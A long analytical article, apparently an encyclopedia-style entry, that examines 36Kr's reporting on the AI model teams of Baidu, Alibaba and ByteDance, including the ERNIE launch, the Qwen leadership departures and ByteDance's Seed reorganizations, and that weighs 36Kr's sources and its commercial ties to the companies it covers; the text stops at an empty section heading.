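# 36Kr's coverage of the large AI models of Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

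## What 36Kr is, and how it covered Baidu's ERNIE Bot

36Kr (36氪) is a Chinese media company based in Beijing that reports on technology, startups and business. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2019. Since 2023 its reporters have followed the artificial intelligence (AI) models of the big Chinese internet companies Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, often relying on unnamed employees. Such reports can include information that the companies do not announce, but they are hard to check.

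The company grew out of a blog about new apps and gadgets that Liu Chengcheng wrote as an engineering student in Beijing. By late 2010 the blog had 19 regular writers. Around then, Liu got to know the Baidu co-founder Wang Xiao at a party for university alumni, and Wang later invested 300,000 yuan in the blog. Liu set up 36Kr in December 2010. He named it after krypton, element 36, because he is a fan of Superman, whose home planet is Krypton.

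Very little of 36Kr's revenue comes from readers. For 2025, the company reported 441 advertising customers, who spent an average of 407,400 yuan each, and 144 customers for other business services, who spent an average of 230,300 yuan each. It had 125 institutional subscribers, all of them investors, and no individual subscribers. These figures put advertising revenue at about 180 million yuan, or 79% of the 228 million yuan in total revenue listed by edgar.tools, a site that summarizes American securities filings.

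Some of 36Kr's customers are companies its reporters cover. In its English-language profile, 36Kr names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among its corporate clients and offers services ranging from public relations to guidance on a stock market listing. The profile doesn't mention ByteDance, but it lists only some of the clients.

Alibaba also had a closer link to 36Kr for a time, through its financial affiliate Ant Group. Ant invested in 36Kr in 2015 and held 15.1% of the company before selling its entire stake, according to Li's *South China Morning Post* article *Alibaba affiliate Ant sells stake in tech news site 36Kr*. Ant Group's shareholding statement, *Schedule 13G* (2022), is dated 11 March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Ant had sold its stake before Chinese companies began racing to build chatbots.

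All four internet companies train foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that can support many products. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, calls its model family ERNIE (Wenxin in Chinese) and its chatbot ERNIE Bot (Wenxin Yiyan). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models in its Tongyi Lab, and many of them are free to download. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, calls both its AI assistant and its models Doubao, and its Seed research division trains the models. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has the Hunyuan models and an assistant app called Yuanbao.

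A few more terms recur in the coverage. A model first learns from large amounts of data in a stage called pre-training, then goes through post-training, which shapes how it answers and acts. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights and run it. 36Kr usually calls such models "open source", a looser use of the phrase, since the training data and code may stay private. Engineers use "AI infrastructure", or "infra", to mean the computing systems and software that train and run models.

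### Own reports, syndicated articles and translations

An article on 36Kr's site may not be 36Kr's reporting. The company's own reports name a staff writer and an editor, and are sometimes labelled "exclusive". Many of those on AI come from a team called Intelligence Emergence (智能涌现). The site also republishes articles by outside outlets and authors, and credits the source. 36Kr chose to publish these articles, but somebody else found the sources and judged how far to trust them. Citing one as "36Kr reported" wrongly implies that 36Kr's newsroom did that work.

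The English edition, at eu.36kr.com, makes the difference easier to miss because it translates names word for word. It calls the startup Moonshot AI "Dark Side of the Moon", the literal meaning of its Chinese name, so a reader who searches for Moonshot may not find the article. Even Intelligence Emergence appears under other names, including "Intelligent Emergence" and "AI Emergence".

KrASIA, a separate English-language site, publishes edited adaptations of 36Kr articles. It has called 36Kr its parent company, but 36Kr's annual report, as summarized by edgar.tools, describes the site's operator as an associate. KrASIA's versions read better and sometimes add cautions, but their bylines can be confusing. *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions* (Cheng, 2026) has Cheng's byline at the top, while a note at the bottom credits Xiao Xi with writing it for 36Kr. Readers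 have to check the Chinese original to find out whose reporting it was.

### The launch of 16 March 2023

Baidu was the first of China's big technology companies to present a rival to ChatGPT. A week before the launch, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees were deeply uneasy about the rush and that some had been selling their Baidu shares, according to *Countdown to ERNIE* (Zhang, 2023), a survey of the Chinese press for the newsletter ChinaTalk. One blogger whom Zhang translated expected the bot to be "an idiot", and guessed that Baidu had not trained ERNIE mainly for conversation until ChatGPT became popular and was using the weeks before the launch to catch up.

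The launch took place at Baidu's Beijing headquarters on 16 March 2023, a day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, spoke for about half an hour, using slides and recordings of the bot but no live demonstration. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% while Li was speaking and closed 6.4% down, according to Feng and Pan (2023), in *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*. Baidu's competitor Alibaba owns their newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, but the technology news site TechNode also described pre-recorded clips and put the fall at 6.36%.

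At first, only people with an invitation could use ERNIE Bot. Li promised wider access soon but set no date, as Caixin's *Baidu Launches Challenger to ChatGPT in Global AI Race* (2023) noted. About 650 companies had signed up as partners and were to get priority. Baidu said that within an hour of the event, 30,000 businesses had applied to test the programming interface, which would let them build the bot into their own software.

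The share price is a poor measure of the bot itself. Taylor (2023), in *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut*, put the loss in market value at $3 billion, but the stock had gained 15% in February on the news that a chatbot was coming, and even after the fall it was nearly 24% above its level at the start of the year. Google had also used a recorded demonstration for its chatbot Bard in February.

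According to TechNode, 36Kr reported the next day that Baidu had kept training the chatbot right up to the press conference and had not finished discussing how to charge for it. 36Kr cited several sources, but TechNode did not say who they were or where they worked.

The claim about training fits the *Journal*'s account of a rush. It would also help to explain the recordings, since a model that is still changing is risky to show live. Li also told the audience that the bot was far from perfect in Li's own tests. None of this confirms the claim. Even if the report is accurate, it is weaker evidence of trouble than it may sound, because developers often adjust a model until shortly before release.

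The claim about charging is easier to check against later events. On 27 March, ten days after 36Kr's report, Baidu presented Wenxin Qianfan, a platform for business customers, at a meeting it had planned as a public event but closed to outsiders at the last minute. The price was 0.012 yuan per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text. TechNode (2023) converted this to $0.0017, about 15% less than the $0.002 that OpenAI charged. So either the discussions ended quickly, or 36Kr's sources meant the public chatbot. The question of charging for the chatbot stayed open for much longer. In February 2025 Baidu announced that ERNIE Bot would become free for everyone from 1 April. Fortune (2025) reported the decision in the context of fierce competition and Baidu's loss of an early lead. In March Baidu brought the change forward.

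Other Chinese writers were much ruder about the launch. 牧歌 (2023) compared it to watching the Chinese men's football team, whose fans expect a defeat and are still disappointed by how the team loses, and found Li's white belt more striking than the technology. The article, *文心一言,一场中国男足式的发布会*, appeared on the technology site TMTPost, which had taken it from another outlet, so 36Kr is not the only site that syndicates. It is entertaining, but someone watching the broadcast could have written nearly all of it, whereas 36Kr's two claims needed people who knew what was happening inside Baidu.

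### Partner and reporter

36Kr was by then one of Baidu's partners, having joined in February 2023 in the wave of sign-ups that brought in the 650 companies. In a statement to investors on 31 March, two weeks after the launch, 36Kr (2023) described itself as part of the first batch of partners and said it expected ERNIE Bot to help it produce content faster and at lower cost. It also praised AI tools for translation and preliminary drafts of articles.

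In August 2023 the two companies went further and formed a strategic partnership. Under the terms KrASIA published, 36Kr could use Baidu's language model and Xiling, Baidu's digital avatar platform, to make content. The partners also planned a marketplace for applications built on large models, a joint product for media and business customers, and courses to teach companies about AI. Feng Dagang, 36Kr's chief executive, called Baidu "a pioneer in the field of artificial intelligence".

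These ties gave 36Kr a commercial interest in ERNIE's success. A marketplace for AI applications is worth more if businesses think well of the underlying models, and it would be awkward to offer companies an introductory AI course while publishing an article that calls the partner's model second-rate. The most likely effects are that editors would pass over a critical story, soften a headline, or run an interview instead of an investigation, all of which would be hard to see from outside. Invented facts are much less likely. The partnership could also have given reporters better access, which would make some articles more accurate but also more dependent on Baidu's goodwill.

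On 17 March 2023, the day after a launch that had gone badly, 36Kr published two facts that did not help Baidu, even though it was already a partner. This counts against the simplest suspicion, that the partnership kept 36Kr from publishing such facts. But it is only one article, and it came out five months before the larger agreement.

In November 2024, Zhou Xinyu reported for 36Kr on Baidu World, the company's annual event, in an article that KrASIA adapted as *Baidu is all-in on AI, but Sora-style advances remain premature*. Most of the article reports what executives said on stage. They said that ERNIE was handling more than 1.5 billion calls a day, nearly ten times as many as six months earlier, and that Baidu would not rush to match Sora, OpenAI's video generator, because models working with images still hallucinated too much. 36Kr also had good access to the company, and Wang Ying,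 a Baidu vice president, spoke to it directly about selling subscriptions. The article is a useful record of Baidu's position, but it leaves out what customers or competitors thought of ERNIE.

### Open weights, new managers and a lost place

Baidu had by then begun to lose its lead. Chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot AI had overtaken ERNIE Bot in popularity, and developers abroad paid more attention to the open models of Alibaba and DeepSeek, a Chinese startup whose cheap reasoning model became famous in early 2025. Fortune reported this in March 2025, when Baidu promised to make ERNIE an open model from 30 June. Until then, Robin Li had repeatedly argued that only closed models made commercial sense.

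Baidu released ten variants of ERNIE 4.5 on 30 June, as planned, the largest with 424 billion parameters, according to *Baidu open-sources Ernie 4.5 multimodal AI model* (Fan, 2025) in *China Daily*. The Apache 2.0 license allows commercial use, and TechNode (2025) reported that the weights were available on Baidu's own platform and the code-sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub. The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, called the release a major reversal and attributed it to pressure from DeepSeek. KrASIA's *Baidu open-sources Ernie 4.5 models* (2025), a brief of a few lines, also noted that Baidu had previously kept its models proprietary, and repeated Baidu's claim that a 300-billion-parameter version had beaten DeepSeek's V3.

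The reorganizations started on 25 November 2025, when Baidu split its model work into a foundation model department under Wu Tian and an applied model department under Jia Lei. Both reported directly to Robin Li, according to Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025). Within a week employees were telling reporters about layoffs. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Dec. 1)* (2025) reported cuts of 10% to 25% across various business lines, and nearly 30% in some departments, the largest in recent years.

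According to 36Kr's article of early 2026, which KrASIA adapted under Cheng's name, the purpose of the split was for the foundation team to reach the best benchmark scores in the world and for the applied team to make smaller, faster and cheaper models. The article opened with Robin Li's first internal address of the year, so its author knew at least some of what Li was telling staff. It also described ERNIE 5.0, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that Baidu had released on 22 January. Baidu claimed that it beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 High across more than 40 benchmarks.

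It was optimistic about Baidu's prospects. It argued that the contest among Chinese assistants had narrowed to Doubao, ERNIE and Qwen, and that Baidu had a structural advantage because it could put ERNIE inside a search app with more than 700 million monthly users. ERNIE Bot had passed 200 million monthly users by the *Journal*'s count. That figure is a better measure of Baidu's reach than of people's preference for ERNIE, because tapping a button in the middle of an app already on the phone takes less intent than downloading a separate assistant.

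Baidu changed the new structure within six months, setting up a Baidu Model Committee of young researchers over the two departments in May 2026. CnTechPost's *Baidu steps up AI offensive with new model committee* (2026), which drew on a report from the Chinese outlet China Star Market, interpreted this as a further centralization of model research. Wu Tian gave up leadership of the foundation model department the same month. Sun Tianxiang, a 29-year-old with a doctorate from Fudan University who had just joined the company, took over in July. A Baidu insider told the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) that the expected change had finally come. Leiphone's *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人* added that Sun would need a real success to show that Baidu could still compete.

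王 (2026), in *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*, an overview for the business publication EqualOcean, sees the changes as Robin Li taking back command of the models. Wang Haifeng, the chief technology officer, had led the work on the first ERNIE Bot. An industry insider close to Baidu told EqualOcean that the company had focused too much on technology and been slow to turn it into business. Baidu's market value had fallen from a peak of more than $120 billion in 2021 to about $35 billion. That drop makes impatience among Baidu's leaders easy to believe, but the article's account of Li's dissatisfaction with Wang is an outsider's interpretation.

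Baidu also reorganized its cloud division, which sells ERNIE to businesses. At the end of August, TechNode relayed a report by LatePost, a Chinese business publication that competes with 36Kr for this kind of story, that Baidu Cloud had separated its work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, from its business of supplying models. In late October, Baidu reduced the division to two layers, infrastructure and agents, according to 钛媒体's *百度AI云重整阵型*. Wu Tian left Baidu altogether around the same time. A Baidu public relations manager confirmed the departure in a social media post on 29 October, as 可 (2026) reported in *吴甜已离职，百度基础模型进展持续推进* for the *National Business Daily*. 36Kr's competitors broke the May and August 2026 stories about Baidu's internal changes.

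The harshest judgment of ERNIE on 36Kr's site that year came from outside its newsroom. In July 2026 36Kr republished an article whose author argued that ERNIE had dropped out of comparisons with rival models. About half a year earlier, 36Kr had placed ERNIE among the last three contenders. The two judgments don't strictly contradict each other, since the earlier one concerned assistants with large numbers of users and the later one concerned whether people still measured other models against ERNIE. Because the July article was an outside opinion, it is not evidence that 36Kr's reporters had changed their minds. 36Kr did, however, publish a damaging opinion about a company with which it had formed a partnership.

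Baidu soon conceded part of the July article's main claim. TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) reports that Baidu's management said in August that ERNIE would return to the industry's top tier, which implies that it had left. This statement supports the claim better than the article's appearance on 36Kr's site does.

On 6 November Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which it had pre-trained on 33.5 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which keeps running costs down by using only 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters for each token. Outsiders can run it and compare it with its rivals, but it is less than an eighth the size of ERNIE 5.0, so they would learn little from it about the best Baidu can do. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) presented the release as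 a turn away from Li's case for closed models, but Baidu had already made that turn with ERNIE 4.5, sixteen months earlier. On 12 November Baidu (2026) announced its latest ERNIE models alongside a wider range of AI products.

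## Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and the resignation of Lin Junyang

Alibaba released its first chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, without a press conference on 7 April 2023, three weeks after Baidu's launch. It put up a website without notice, asked visitors for a phone number and an email address, and admitted only corporate clients and a few media outlets (TechNode, 2023). In its own announcement, Alibaba invited developers in China to apply to test the programming interface. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of its cloud division, said in the announcement that cloud computing and AI models would both be essential to the next stage of AI. Alibaba already rented out computing power on a large scale, so it could hope to earn money from a model without charging for the model itself.

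### Free models and paid cloud services

In early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Alibaba opened a model-sharing platform called ModelScope with nearly 400 models from its research institute, DAMO Academy, according to Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. It released the first Qwen weights in August 2023. In December it added Qwen-72B and Qwen-1.8B, which have 72 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. IT Brief Asia's *Jingren Zhou stories* lists both in its release history.

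Large Chinese technology companies spent much of 2023 debating whether to release model weights, and how aggressively. Several former members of Alibaba's model team described the debate to 36Kr. They said Alibaba committed early to releasing weights because managers pushed for it, including Zhou Chang, a former technical head of Qwen, and Lin Junyang, Zhou's successor. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, KrASIA's adaptation of a 36Kr article from March 2026, includes their account.

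Other accounts give more credit to Zhou Jingren, Lin's boss. Pandaily called Zhou Jingren the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models, and insiders told Caixin much the same, according to the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). Both versions can be true if Zhou Chang and Lin argued for releasing weights and Zhou Jingren approved it. Former team members may also have tended to credit their own managers, and after Lin left, it suited Alibaba to show that the strategy had never depended on him.

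36Kr reports that Lin took over in 2022 after Zhou Chang had departed, but also that Zhou Chang was still pushing for open models at Alibaba in 2023. Caixin also says Lin took charge of Qwen in 2022. A timeline attached to its *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) says Zhou Chang left for ByteDance in 2024, after which Alibaba began arbitration over a non-compete agreement. Perhaps Zhou Chang gave up the Qwen post in 2022 and stayed at Alibaba until 2024.

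36Kr reported that Alibaba benefited commercially from giving Qwen models away in two ways. Early releases brought quick feedback from developers, which Alibaba used to improve the next round of training. The models also brought in cloud customers. Qwen came in many sizes and handled several kinds of data, so companies and universities could usually find a version that suited them, and some bought related services from Alibaba Cloud once they were running it in real products.

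The last step is the weak one, since a company can run an open-weight model just as well on a competitor's servers. 36Kr acknowledged that the financial value was hard to measure, and pointed out that Meta had spent billions of dollars on its free Llama models without a return that was easy to find in its accounts. LatePost reported in March 2026 that some people inside Alibaba worried that free weights were reducing sales of paid access to the models. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* translates the LatePost article.

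Alibaba's models were already less open than its public position suggested. In July 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, was still describing Qwen as open in every size and type of model, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). From late 2025, however, Alibaba kept the weights of its top models private, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes, while continuing to release smaller models.

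### The staff meeting of 4 March 2026

On 2 March 2026 the Qwen team released four small Qwen3.5 models for phones and similar devices, and Elon Musk praised them on X. Lin handed in his resignation the next day. At 00:11 on 4 March he posted on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Lin had studied linguistics at Peking University and joined Alibaba in 2019. In 2025, at 32, he became the company's youngest employee to reach P10, one of its highest technical ranks.

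LatePost published its story first and focused on why Lin had left. 36Kr published its exclusive later that day, written by Deng Yongyi with contributions from Zhou Xinyu, who had covered Baidu World in 2024. It was mainly about an emergency meeting that the Tongyi Lab had held hours earlier, and the detail suggests that the reporters had sources who attended.

Three senior managers answered questions: Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive; Jiang Fang, its head of personnel; and Zhou Jingren. Liu Dayiheng, one of the leaders of the Qwen team, raised the staff's concerns about a planned reorganization, the direction of the models, and the arrival of Zhou Hao, a researcher from Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini 3.0.

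They also asked why startups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own model builders were short of computing power and permission to hire. Zhou Jingren conceded that the team had long worked under tight limits. He attributed the difference to historical reasons and said a broader plan was coming, but gave no details. Qwen insiders had previously complained to 36Kr about the same shortages. A likely reason for the shortage of computing power is that chips used to train Qwen can't also be rented to Alibaba Cloud's paying customers, though nobody at the meeting is reported to have said so.

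The managers insisted that the reorganization was an expansion of Qwen and had nothing to do with office politics. Jiang admitted that they had communicated badly. The managers also called the Qwen foundation model the group's top priority, and said that Alibaba would coordinate model development and computing infrastructure at group level. This was good news for a team that wanted more chips, but it also reduced the team's independence.

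36Kr's figures help explain the staff's frustration. The core Qwen team had just over 100 people, and the whole Tongyi Lab had a few hundred working on models. Since 2023 they had released more than 400 open models while trying to keep Alibaba's private flagship competitive with the best in the world. More than one team member told 36Kr that Lin's leadership was a central reason they had achieved so much with fewer resources than their competitors.

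The planned reorganization would have broken up the structure Lin had built. Qwen had its own staff for pre-training, post-training and infrastructure, so one team could take a model from its first training run to release. The Tongyi Lab wanted to divide these people by function and merge them with other groups in the lab, including those behind the image and video model Wan and the speech model Bailing. Lin had also tried to combine teams since 2025, but he wanted to unite the staff working on language, images, video and code. His team had once proposed merging with the Wan team, and when that failed, it built its own image model.

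LatePost drew a firmer connection between the plan and the resignation. It reported that the split would reduce the number of people Lin managed and conflicted with his view that pre-training, post-training and infrastructure teams should work closely together. It also reported that some executives had called Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product". *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026), published by the financial news service Yicai, gave the same explanation, but in terms so close to LatePost's that it adds little independent support. *China Daily* provided better support two days later, citing a source familiar with the matter who said that a reshuffle of responsibilities had triggered Lin's exit (Cheng Yu, 2026, *Sources*).

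36Kr was more cautious about the cause. In response to rumors that Alibaba had forced Lin out, it confirmed that he had submitted his resignation on 3 March, but people who are pushed out often resign too. It left open whether Lin would really go, saying only that senior managers were still talking to him. Around 2 p.m. that day, Lin had told his "Qwen brothers" on WeChat to carry on as planned, without saying whether he would return.

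Alibaba is a corporate client of 36Kr, and its affiliate Ant Group used to be a large shareholder. 36Kr still published the staff's complaints on the day they made them.

### One article in two English versions

36Kr's English edition and KrASIA both published the exclusive in English, but their versions differ on when the meeting began, what Liu's job was, and who said that Lin was worth $100 million.

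KrASIA reported that the meeting started "at around noon". Geopolitechs' translation from the Chinese gives 13:00, as does a machine translation quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, so the Chinese article almost certainly gave that time. The Chinese article also placed the meeting twelve hours after Lin's post at 00:11, and KrASIA's editors may have calculated noon from that.

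KrASIA calls Liu the lead for reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward that is usually part of post-training. Geopolitechs' translation gives Liu the same title, so KrASIA seems to have followed the Chinese text. However, DoNews, citing LatePost, reported that after Lin's departure Liu was running pre-training and also overseeing post-training and coding. Both descriptions could be right, since Liu's duties probably grew when the others left.

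The disagreement over the $100 million is harder to resolve, because Geopolitechs did not translate that passage. KrASIA attributes the remark, which was a compliment rather than an offer, to an AI executive at ByteDance. If the attribution is correct, the figure deserves some attention, because ByteDance had already hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba and would have had a good idea of how much it cost to hire such people.

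KrASIA says as much, and adds that the valuation is a personal opinion, not a market benchmark. It also cautions that Alibaba had not confirmed the employees' view that the company's AI strategy was diverging from the model team's priorities. These caveats make KrASIA's version safer to cite on contested points, but it is less useful as a record of the meeting because it paraphrases remarks that the Chinese article quoted. It reduces Jiang's admission that "we may not have handled this properly" to a statement that internal communication had been insufficient, and it omits the managers' vow that "we must surpass the competition." KrASIA also puts ByteDance's Seed division at close to 2,000 people, while the English edition puts it at nearly 1,000.

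### Who left, and how the list traveled

36Kr reported that three others were leaving with Lin: Hui Binyuan, who led the coding models; Yu Bowen, who led post-training; and Li Kaixin, a core contributor to Qwen3.5. It added that many younger researchers had resigned the same day.

Hui doesn't belong on the list. Caixin reported that Hui had left in January, and LatePost and Yicai both reported that Hui was at Meta by then. According to LatePost, Lin had taken over the coding team himself and was still advertising for recruits the week before he resigned. *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) cites a post that may explain the mistake. After Lin's announcement, Hui wrote "bye qwen, me too", which looks like a new resignation to anyone who doesn't know about the job at Meta. The evidence for the other two names is stronger. Li Kaixin published a farewell message, and Caixin and LatePost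 both reported that Yu left on 4 March, although Yicai gives the date as 2 March.

The error matters because the list was the most alarming part of the story. The heads of coding and post-training resigning on the same day as Lin would be closer to a collapse than to the personnel problem of one leader resigning over a reorganization. An investor told 36Kr that rebuilding could delay Qwen by six months to a year "if this group really leaves".

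Willison published the list in English on 4 March on his blog, which many programmers read. He quoted the entries for all three people from a Google Translate version of the Chinese article, which rendered Qwen as a "Big Data Model". He pointed readers who might not know 36Kr to its Wikipedia entry. That was a reasonable check on 36Kr's general reputation, but it couldn't reveal that one of the names was wrong. He wrote cautiously that the members had "apparently resigned" and that everything was still unsettled. He also repeated, as unconfirmed, the claim that Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen. 36Kr had reported that Zhou Hao's role was still under discussion.

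The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* credited 36Kr for the names, including Hui's, but its headline presented several separate departures as a group exit led by Lin. TechNode relayed LatePost's report in a short item that covered Lin's resignation and the reorganization without naming anyone else. KrASIA avoided the mistake about Hui because it mentioned "key leads responsible for different model domains" without naming them.

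36Kr's background facts were less reliable than its reporting from the meeting. It said Qwen's open models went up to 235 billion parameters, but Willison's post of the same day mentions Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a 397-billion-parameter model whose weights Alibaba had released on 17 February. The lower figure was correct for the previous generation, so the reporters probably reused an old paragraph. KrASIA's version also lists Qwen3.5 as a 2025 release and dates OpenAI's leadership crisis to 2024 instead of November 2023. These easily checked errors cast little doubt on 36Kr's account of what people said in the meeting, but they are a reason to check its technical figures against other sources.

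### Qwen after Lin

Alibaba confirmed the resignation on 5 March. Wu told staff by email that Zhou Jingren would continue to lead the Tongyi Lab and that a new foundation model support group would coordinate the work, according to Li (2026), in *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up*. The group would gather resources from across the company, according to eHangzhou's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026). This matches the promise of group-level coordination that 36Kr had reported from the meeting the day before, and is the best confirmation of that part of the exclusive. Also on 5 March, Alibaba denied that the core team had resigned collectively or that it was retreating from open models. Lin's last day was 7 March.

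The structure that Wu described in the email did not last long. *Southern Metropolis Daily* listed the changes that followed:

- On 16 March Alibaba put the Tongyi Lab and four other AI businesses into a new group, Alibaba Token Hub, under Wu.
- On 8 April it turned the lab into a full business division. Zhou Jingren ran the division and became chief AI architect, but gave up the post of chief technology officer at Alibaba Cloud.
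- On 8 June it merged the division with another lab to form Token Foundry, which Wu took charge of himself. Zhou Jingren became chief scientist and head of a new research institute.

Some in the industry saw the last change as a demotion with a grander title, and rumors followed within days. From about 11 p.m. on 12 June, posts claiming that Zhou Jingren had resigned spread online. The technology outlet Bianews wrote the next morning that it had received the same tip on 9 June, had doubted it, and was still only half convinced. Articles that 36Kr republished from elsewhere also carried the claim. On 14 June Alibaba called it "pure rumor" and accused people of organizing its spread. Several news organizations published the denial, including the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) in *9988丨阿里巴巴:首席科學家周靖人辭職純屬謠言*, but they were all repeating Alibaba's statement. The denial isn't conclusive, because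 a company can deny a resignation that it is still trying to prevent. But the claim that Zhou resigned is based on anonymous posts and tips, so it should be treated as a rumor.

On 12 August, Lin, who had built Qwen, announced his own company, Pragmatik Labs. The Shanghai company plans to build agents that can work both in software and in physical machines. *腾讯跟投阿里千问前负责人，林俊旸相信AGI"应以此为目标"* (陈, 2026) reports that Gaorong Ventures and HongShan, formerly Sequoia China, led the first round of funding, and that Tencent, one of Alibaba's main competitors, also invested.

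Alibaba continued to release Qwen models after Lin left. It released Qwen3.7-Max with closed weights, followed in August by Qwen3.8-Max, which it said beat Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as Nusca (2026) reported for Fortune. Qwen3.8-Max was Alibaba's largest and most capable model so far, and this time the company let developers customize it. Phoenix's summary of a Bloomberg report presented this as a renewed signal of openness after the internal doubts around the time of Lin's departure. Downloads of Qwen models reached 3 billion that month, according to Fortune (2026), up from a little over 1 billion when Lin left. The total is a better measure of Qwen's popularity with developers than of its quality, though one developer can download a model many times.

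These releases make the investor's warning of a delay of six months to a year look too gloomy, but the warning was conditional, and much of the team stayed, including Liu Dayiheng. On 22 September, six months after speaking for the Qwen staff at the emergency meeting, Liu made his first public appearance as head of Qwen at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026) credited Qwen with more than 460 open models and 300,000 derivatives made by others. It was less positive about the flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, which ranked first on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of agent tasks but only seventh on its general intelligence index. Liu told the audience that Qwen4 was already in training.

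## ByteDance's Doubao and the reorganizations of its Seed division

The Doubao app had 382 million monthly users in June 2026, up 172% in a year, compared with 167 million for Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek, according to QuestMobile figures cited by Caixin Global. As Doubao grew, ByteDance repeatedly reorganized the people who build its models. 36Kr broke some of these stories, but its pages give different headcounts for Seed, the division that trains the models.

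### From one model team to Seed and Flow

According to 36Kr, ByteDance's first large-model team started work in 2023 under Zhu Wenjia. In early 2024, the company raised two AI divisions, Seed and Flow, to its top level. Flow builds products such as Doubao. Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, KrASIA's adaptation of a later 36Kr article, dates the creation of both divisions to the end of 2023. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* dates Seed to early 2023. Most likely, the team formed early that year and became a top-level division around the end of it.

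36Kr reported that Wu Yonghui joined from Google DeepMind in February 2025 to lead Seed's basic research. The South China Morning Post confirmed the appointment through ByteDance employees who could see the company's internal reporting system. Wu had spent 17 years at Google and held the senior technical title of Google Fellow. At ByteDance, Wu reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo, rather than to Zhu, then head of Seed. Several of Zhu's team leaders began reporting to Wu, including Xiang Liang, who had led the development of the Doubao language model. The newspaper cited Chinese media reports that Zhu stayed to work on applications.

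Alibaba owns the newspaper, but reporting lines in a company directory are hard to slant against ByteDance. The newspaper gave Wu's former employer only as Google. The AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026) specifies Google DeepMind and dates the hiring to mid-February 2025. The summary misdates the Doubao 2.0 launch by a year, so it is weak evidence for the hiring date. The newspaper's account is still consistent with February, because it describes the hiring as a response to DeepSeek, whose app had overtaken Doubao in daily users in late January.

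### Four priorities for 2026

On 4 June 2026, 36Kr published an exclusive on ByteDance's AI priorities for the year. The priorities, in order, were world models, keeping the video generator Seedance in the lead, improving at coding, and earning money from Doubao. *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the list in the same order and credits 36Kr.

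A world model simulates an environment and predicts how it will change when someone acts in it. An ordinary video model can produce a clip of a character turning left, but a world model running a game has to work out what the player should see after pressing the key to turn left, and do so fast enough that the player doesn't notice a delay.

ByteDance had been slow to commit to world models. It put Zhou Chang, the former Qwen leader, in charge of world-model research in 2024, but decided that neither the technical approach nor the commercial use was clear enough and that winning in video mattered more. In 2025 it formed two small groups to work on models that control robots. After the Spring Festival of 2026 it merged them and set up another group, under the former Meta researcher Fan Haoqi, to simulate three-dimensional worlds for games and entertainment. Both groups reported to Zhou Chang.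 This history comes from an October commentary by 字母榜, which refers to the June leak without naming 36Kr.

36Kr also reported that world models had the largest data budget of any of ByteDance's model projects, an eight-figure sum in yuan. According to 字母榜, a data supplier put the spending at three to four times what other companies paid. But KrASIA's adaptation of the later data-unit article gives the budget as an eight-figure sum in US dollars. Ten million dollars is about 70 million yuan, so both versions can be right only if the budget was between roughly 70 million and 100 million yuan. KrASIA's figure also covers coding models, which could explain a higher total, but an editor may have confused the currencies.

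Even at the higher figure, first place on 36Kr's list didn't necessarily mean first place in ByteDance's business, though the order may be right for research. Caixin Global reported that the company had named Doubao and its overseas version, Dola, as its two main business priorities for 2026. In December, 字母榜 described world models as a long-term exploration in *15999的新PICO，装得下字节的新“世界”吗？* (2026) and thought that ByteDance was giving more weight to its basic models and to revenue.

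Public evidence is better for activity on Seedance and for revenue. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. The model can generate 30 seconds of video and sound in one pass, twice as long as before, and accepts up to 50 images, video clips and audio clips as references. ByteDance also disclosed that its language-model business had annualized revenue of $4 billion, based on consumption in July. That figure covers the whole business, so it doesn't show how much the Doubao app earns.

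### The Genie 3 target

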